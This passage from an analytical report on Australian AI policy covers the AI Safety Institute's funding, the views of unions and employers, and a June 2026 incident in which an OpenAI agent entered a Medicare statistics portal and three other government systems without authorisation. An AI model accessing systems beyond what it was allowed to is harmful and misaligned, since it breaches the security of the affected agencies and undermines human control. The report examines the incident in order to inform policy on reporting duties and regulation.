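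Charlton defended the new office on ABC Radio National the same day. He said many departments had "equities in this space", meaning that AI affected their responsibilities, and that Albanese was therefore "bringing national leadership to the issue". That is a reason to coordinate the departments, but it only partly answers Taylor's objection. Charlton did not say which decisions the office would speed up or which existing committees it would replace, and coordination alone would not secure a better model for cyber defence.

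The reply also raised a question about Charlton's own policy, because in May he had rejected a central AI authority. He did not contradict himself, since an office that coordinates departments is different from an authority that regulates companies. But the AISI, a branch of the industry department, was already supposed to help departments work together, and the government had evidently decided that it could not do enough.

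Taylor had little support from the employer groups, which mostly liked the office. His colleague Aaron Violi asked a more useful question: whether the government meant to regulate AI or only data centres. Rintoul reports in *Australia's new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies* that Violi accused Albanese and Ayres of conflating the two, after what he called a "really confusing interview" by Ayres. McKellar wanted to know much the same thing. Charlton's radio interview would not have reassured them, because he too moved on to the energy and water that data centres use.

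By late August the Coalition had backed at least one central process, a joint parliamentary committee to examine AI across the whole economy.

### What the unions wanted

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) welcomed the AISI when the government announced it. Its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, called the institute a "vital tool for all regulators", which fits Charlton's policy well. But he also welcomed its promised ability to "hold developers accountable to Australian law" (Pollock, 2025, *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*), a power the AISI never received.

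The ACTU also welcomed the National AI Plan and asked the government to use its existing laws against large technology companies, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. By August 2026 Mitchell was asking for more regulation. He told Middleton that the government had taken "important steps forward", but that workers needed proper protection of their rights and a say in how AI changed their jobs. In his view, the way big businesses had introduced AI had destroyed public support for it.

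One case unions had raised with government and business concerned a supermarket employee with thirty years' experience. An AI system that monitored the checkout flagged products the employee had scanned inaccurately, and the employer issued a written warning and later a final one based on its alerts. The Shop, Distributive and Allied Employees Association, a union for retail workers, said the employee made fewer errors than advertised for AI robots at major distribution centres. Nobody told the employee what error rate was acceptable or how the company checked the alerts.

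This is the union's account, and comparing a cashier with a warehouse robot proves little. The secrecy is the more serious problem. Black argued that Australia already had comprehensive workplace, privacy and discrimination laws, and one of them might help this employee. But it is hard to challenge a warning without knowing how the employer measured the mistakes.

Employers focused on jobs. Black cited government research from July 2026 that found AI had had no significant effect on overall employment growth since it emerged, and that software development roles had risen 25 per cent. Those figures are useful evidence against predictions of mass unemployment, but they are not relevant to the supermarket case, where the employee still had a job and objected to the monitoring.

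Business and unions partly agreed on training. In an ACTU survey in July 2025, 51 per cent of workers thought they needed more training to deal with AI, and Black wanted employers and government to provide more. Employment minister Amanda Rishworth had also been bringing the two sides together in informal meetings, which became the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum in April 2026. The forum let unions make their case regularly, but it did not give the supermarket employee a right to see the data.

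### Charlton and the "pro-bros"

Some Labor politicians and unionists suspected that colleagues were too eager to please American technology companies. Middleton reported fears of a "pro-bros" group (a play on "tech bros") that wanted to remove industrial and legal protections. She also reported that some in the party wanted to attract AI companies to Australia by offering them legal exemptions. Charlton's appointment had worried his more cautious colleagues, but Middleton did not identify him as a member of any such group.

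Her reporting also contains evidence against the suspicion. Labor's Ermington branch, in Charlton's own electorate, had campaigned for communities to have a say in AI policy. Its members worked closely with him and Tony Sheldon to secure commitments from cabinet and negotiate a party-wide position. Sheldon is a former national secretary of the Transport Workers' Union and describes himself as sceptical of technology, so he would be an unlikely ally for someone trying to weaken workplace protections.

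Sheldon had also changed his mind about the law. The Senate committee he chaired had recommended a single AI Act in 2024, but he told Middleton that he had learned a great deal since and no longer thought it was the best option. The government argued that an Act would take too long and might leave gaps in existing laws. A government senator has reasons to defend government policy, but Sheldon's shift still lends that policy some support because he had publicly led the case for the alternative.

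Copyright is another useful test of the companies' influence because it was the issue they cared about most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Australia in late March 2026 and pressed for an exemption that would let developers train models on Australian work. The government had ruled one out, and in July Albanese promised that artists would keep control. If there was a "pro-bros" group, it had not won this argument, although Charlton did argue that the current copyright system served creators poorly, which could lead to changes they dislike.

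Charlton argued that both sides were wrong to treat regulation and economic opportunity as rivals. "We are walking and chewing gum at the same time," he told Middleton in August 2026. He called the two goals "fused" and said the government would "succeed in both or succeed in neither". He expected that if it pursued investment and neglected safety, "bad things will happen", the public would turn against AI and the investment would fail too.

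Most business leaders accepted at least part of the view that safety and growth depend on each other. McKellar thought standards were necessary for public support, and Black said trust made adoption possible. Unions could accept the view too, since it gave the government an economic reason to protect workers. But people who share it can still disagree about how much regulation safety or growth needs.

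"Both or neither" is also too strong. Sheldon and Charlton both cited Uber as a warning, Sheldon because it undermined labour law and Charlton because the profits went overseas. Sheldon said governments were slow to act because Uber had become so popular with customers. A company can evidently succeed for years while harming its workers. Australians also use AI widely, though most say they do not trust it.

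Charlton's claim is stronger for data centres, which need land, power and planning approval. In a DemosAU poll, only 23 per cent of Australians said they would be happy to have one built nearby. Residents can block construction even if they would never give up chatbots themselves. Rules on power and water might win some of them over, but Black's warning about investment would still apply, and Charlton would have to decide how much investment he was willing to lose.

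## Whether the Institute had enough money and power

Even people who welcomed the AISI doubted that it had enough money to test frontier models properly, or that it could do much with the results without legal powers. The argument about money relied mostly on comparisons with other countries. In June 2026, the month the AISI opened, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, which gave critics a real case to cite when discussing the institute's lack of powers.

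### The budget next to other countries' budgets

In her response to Charlton's July speech, Weatherall said the AISI had A$29.4 million over four years and questioned whether that was enough. She compared it with the budgets of similar institutes in Canada, Singapore and Britain. The table divides her totals by the number of years, then by each country's approximate population.

| Country | Total budget | Per year | Population | Per person per year |
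|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.4 million over four years | A$7.35 million | 28 million | 26 cents |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | A$10 million | 41.5 million | 24 cents |
| Singapore | A$11 million a year | A$11 million | 6.1 million | A$1.80 |
| Britain | A$460 million over three or four years | A$115–153 million | 70 million | A$1.64–2.19 |

Weatherall doesn't say how many years the British money covers. Britain's 2025 spending review set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for four, so the table shows the result for both periods.

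Canada spends about a third more than Australia each year but slightly less per person. Singapore spends about seven times as much per person as Australia, and Britain six to eight times as much.

Spending per person measures the burden on each country's taxpayers, but it is a poor guide to what an institute can do, because testing a frontier model costs about the same whether the country has six million people or seventy million. Total yearly spending is a better guide, and Australia's is the lowest of the four. Britain spends at least fifteen times as much. Still, Australia is not far behind Canada or Singapore, and it would be odd to expect a country of its size to match the world leader.

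Weatherall also pointed out that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. At 70 US cents to the Australian dollar, OpenAI spent the AISI's yearly budget about every two and a half hours. But the AISI only has to examine models, not build them, and even Britain's budget looks tiny by this measure.

As a rough estimate, if each specialist cost A$250,000 a year including overheads, the whole yearly budget would pay for 29 people and leave nothing for computing. They would have to do all of the AISI's work, not only the testing, so they probably could not test every important model in depth.

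Weatherall reported that a significantly larger budget had strong support at the AI Safety Forum, where Charlton gave his speech. The audience included many AI safety researchers, who would be expected to want more money for their field but were also among the people best placed to know what the testing costs.

### What Charlton said the Institute had achieved

Charlton told the forum that the government was building "a national testing capability", not a think tank, and described the people it had hired. The AISI's head, Kate Conroy, is a philosopher and air force reservist. Paul Salmon, an expert in safety science, was to start that month as its research lead in the field. Other staff had worked at Google DeepMind and at Britain's AI Security Institute, which Charlton called the global leader in understanding frontier risks.

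In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes, which gave the AISI access to their testing methods, expertise and intelligence on advanced AI. These agreements are Charlton's best answer to the comparison with Britain, although he did not present them that way. If the British institute already has a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, Australia does not need to pay to develop its own. But the AISI still needs its own people to run the test, and an agreement between governments does not oblige a company to provide the model.

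Two research projects were also under way. The AISI is working with the Gradient Institute to study how AI agents interact, including how a malicious instruction or a plain error might spread from one agent to the next. CSIRO, the national science agency, leads the other project, which examines how people can oversee and check very capable AI systems at scale. The AISI and British partners support that project, and Charlton expected results later in 2026. Sharing projects lets the AISI draw on researchers whose salaries it may not have to pay in full.

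Charlton was proudest of the AISI's speed. He said it was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, "Not in year three. Not after a review." That is quick for a new government body. However, he did not name the models, describe the tests or say whether the developers had given the AISI more access than an ordinary customer has. "Testing" could mean anything from running a published set of questions on a public chatbot to spending weeks with an unreleased model.

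Charlton did not mention the budget in the speech. A month later he gave a long interview to the podcaster Joseph Walker, Walker (2026), *Australia's Plan to Turn Compute Into Sovereign AI*, and neither the AISI nor its funding came up. Walker wanted to talk about data centres and home-grown AI, so Charlton was hardly avoiding the subject.

In the interview, Walker asked Charlton how the government could hire people to build Australian models when the big laboratories offered senior staff tens of millions of dollars. Charlton answered that a stronger local industry would produce more talent. To help create one, the government expects companies that build large data centres to contribute to Australian research, for example by offering researchers computing power on favourable terms. The AISI recruits from much the same pool and also needs computing power, so it might benefit from these contributions.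 Charlton did not suggest this, and the government was still working out how the expectation would apply.

### How the Medicare portal breach unfolded

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the agent opened public and non-public files. The files held aggregated medical statistics, and the government said the agent had not reached any individual's medical data. The agent also gained access to three other government systems.

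OpenAI learned of the incident in August but did not notify the Australian government until mid-September. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and Reuters, describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. OpenAI used AI to help write it. The government may have caused some of the later delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts showed "delays and worries in Canberra".

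Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late notice, as Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). The next day the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the delay "utterly unacceptable" but the impact "relatively minor". He said a taskforce would examine whether OpenAI had broken Australian law and whether that law was still adequate.

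OpenAI said the access was unintentional. It published an apology on 29 September, admitting that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI.

The prime minister's department carried out a rapid review with the AISI, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for cyber defence, and other bodies. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It kept the report secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the report showed that Australia already had "really good cybersecurity protections in place", but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the report.

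### What the Institute could have required of OpenAI

The AISI could not have required OpenAI to do anything. It could have asked for access to the agent before OpenAI used it, but OpenAI could have refused. If OpenAI had agreed, the AISI could have tested whether the agent would enter systems without permission. The AISI could also have passed on a warning to Services Australia, but it had no way to penalise OpenAI for reporting late.

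An institute with as much funding as Britain's but no powers would still have learned of the breach only when OpenAI chose to write to it.

It is less clear that earlier testing would have prevented the breach. OpenAI had full access to its own agent and far more staff than the AISI, yet did not find out until August what the agent had done in June. A small outside team might easily have missed the problem too. The breach is therefore much stronger evidence for compulsory reporting than for compulsory testing.

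Even a reporting rule would have solved only part of the problem. A company can report only what it knows about, so a strict deadline might have brought the notice forward from mid-September to August, but not to June. OpenAI would have needed better monitoring of its own agents to give notice in June.

The breach also exposed a weakness in Charlton's plan to have the AISI identify a risk and allocate it to the right agency. Services Australia could secure the portal, the Signals Directorate could look for damage and the police could investigate, but none of them could start until somebody knew about the intrusion. Australia's existing rules on reporting data breaches and cyber incidents mostly apply to the organisation whose data or systems are affected, so they don't help when only the intruder's developer knows what happened.

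The government's contacts at the companies may have been useful in other ways, but they were no substitute for a duty to report. In the interview recorded on 7 August, Charlton told Walker that the government had "good contacts inside the frontier" laboratories and learned from them how they used their own models. OpenAI discovered the breach that month and told the government weeks later.

Charlton's July speech about catching misbehaving AI in the laboratory was also unluckily timed. By then, an agent had entered four Australian government systems, though neither he nor OpenAI knew it.

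### The plan of 10 November

On the day the government released the recommendations, Albanese announced that it would regulate frontier developers. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the rules would cover all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, the government was considering six duties. Companies would have to:

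- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties and could impose "significant penalties". Information Age reported that the AISI would carry out the independent assessments. The AISI would therefore still not be a regulator, but the new regulator could penalise a company that refused to let the AISI examine a model.

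The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not yet said what "rapidly" means, how large the penalties will be or which models count as frontier. The law would cover only companies operating in Australia, but an agent can break into an Australian website from anywhere. OpenAI would presumably be covered because it has many Australian customers. A foreign laboratory with no business in the country might not be, and a fine would be hard to collect from it.

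The review's recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. The third is that the government "consider" compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety problems, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. In the fourth, the review suggests protecting developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses, similar to existing rules that restrict how the government may use what a company tells it about a cyber attack.

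The eighth recommendation is that officials consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the new rules. It also raises the possibility of a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent ...". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". He was concerned that hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, while an AI agent can break into a system without being told to.

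The fourth and eighth recommendations could conflict. Fear of prosecution gives companies a reason to keep quiet about near misses, but too much protection leaves them with less reason to prevent further incidents. Parliament could reduce the conflict by protecting companies that report promptly and reserving criminal penalties for those that conceal incidents or ignore known risks.

### Whether penalties would work

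Several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI's prosecution before the announcement, but the company will not face criminal penalties over the June breach. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. He also did not say whether the breach would have been illegal under the new rules.

Toby Walsh thought the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable. "We've tried fining them, and we're not the only ones," he said, arguing that the companies were so rich that it was "almost impossible to fine them enough". He did not mention Charlton in those remarks.

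Walsh is right that an ordinary fine would mean little. A penalty of A$50 million is less than OpenAI spent on research and development in an average day in 2025. But parliament could tie the maximum penalty to a company's turnover, as the Privacy Act already does in some cases, and a large enough share would hurt any company. The offence in the eighth recommendation falls short of what Walsh wants, because it would apply to the company and not necessarily to its executives.

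The Australian Computer Society asked a more practical question about who would carry out the assessments. The November plan makes evaluations compulsory, which adds to the AISI's existing work. Neither Xinhua nor Bot Mutiny mentioned extra money for the AISI in reporting the plan. If the budget stays at about A$7 million a year, the AISI may gain the right to examine models but not have enough money to do so thoroughly.

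### A concession or an addition

The plan can be read as an admission that the critics were right. The six duties cover most of what Greg Sadler and Good Ancestors had wanted from companies that build general-purpose models. Charlton had relied on existing regulators, but after the breach the government decided to create a new one.

It can also be read as a narrow addition to an otherwise unchanged policy. Each existing regulator would still deal with AI in its own field. The consumer safety priorities that the Attorney-General's Department published for six ministers in July 2026 still divide the work among their portfolios. The November plan would not help someone challenge an automated decision to reject a rental application, and it does not bring back the ten guardrails.

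Charlton's own reasoning is consistent with this second reading. He thought a central authority suited clearly bounded sectors, and frontier development, which only a few companies do, is much closer to that than AI in general. A regulator for those companies would not have to duplicate the medicines regulator's work. He could have made that argument before the breach, but in July he was still describing frontier risks at length without proposing a regulator for the developers.

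Both readings are partly right, because the critics wanted different things. The government has conceded, at least in principle, the main point to those who wanted duties on developers, but very little to those who wanted a broad law on high-risk uses of AI. The second group can fairly say that a minor breach of a statistics website achieved more in two months than years of consultation on harms to ordinary people.

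It is unclear how Charlton sees the change. The joint media release announcing the Australian AI Standards in July carried his name alongside those of Albanese and Ayres. The Prime Minister made the November announcement, and the ministers whose explanations Information Age quoted were Burke and Marles. Charlton's interview with Walker took place before the government knew about the breach. He said in it that "things that I thought were going to be true six months ago" had turned out not to be, but he was talking about the pace of AI in general, not about whether Australia needed a regulator.
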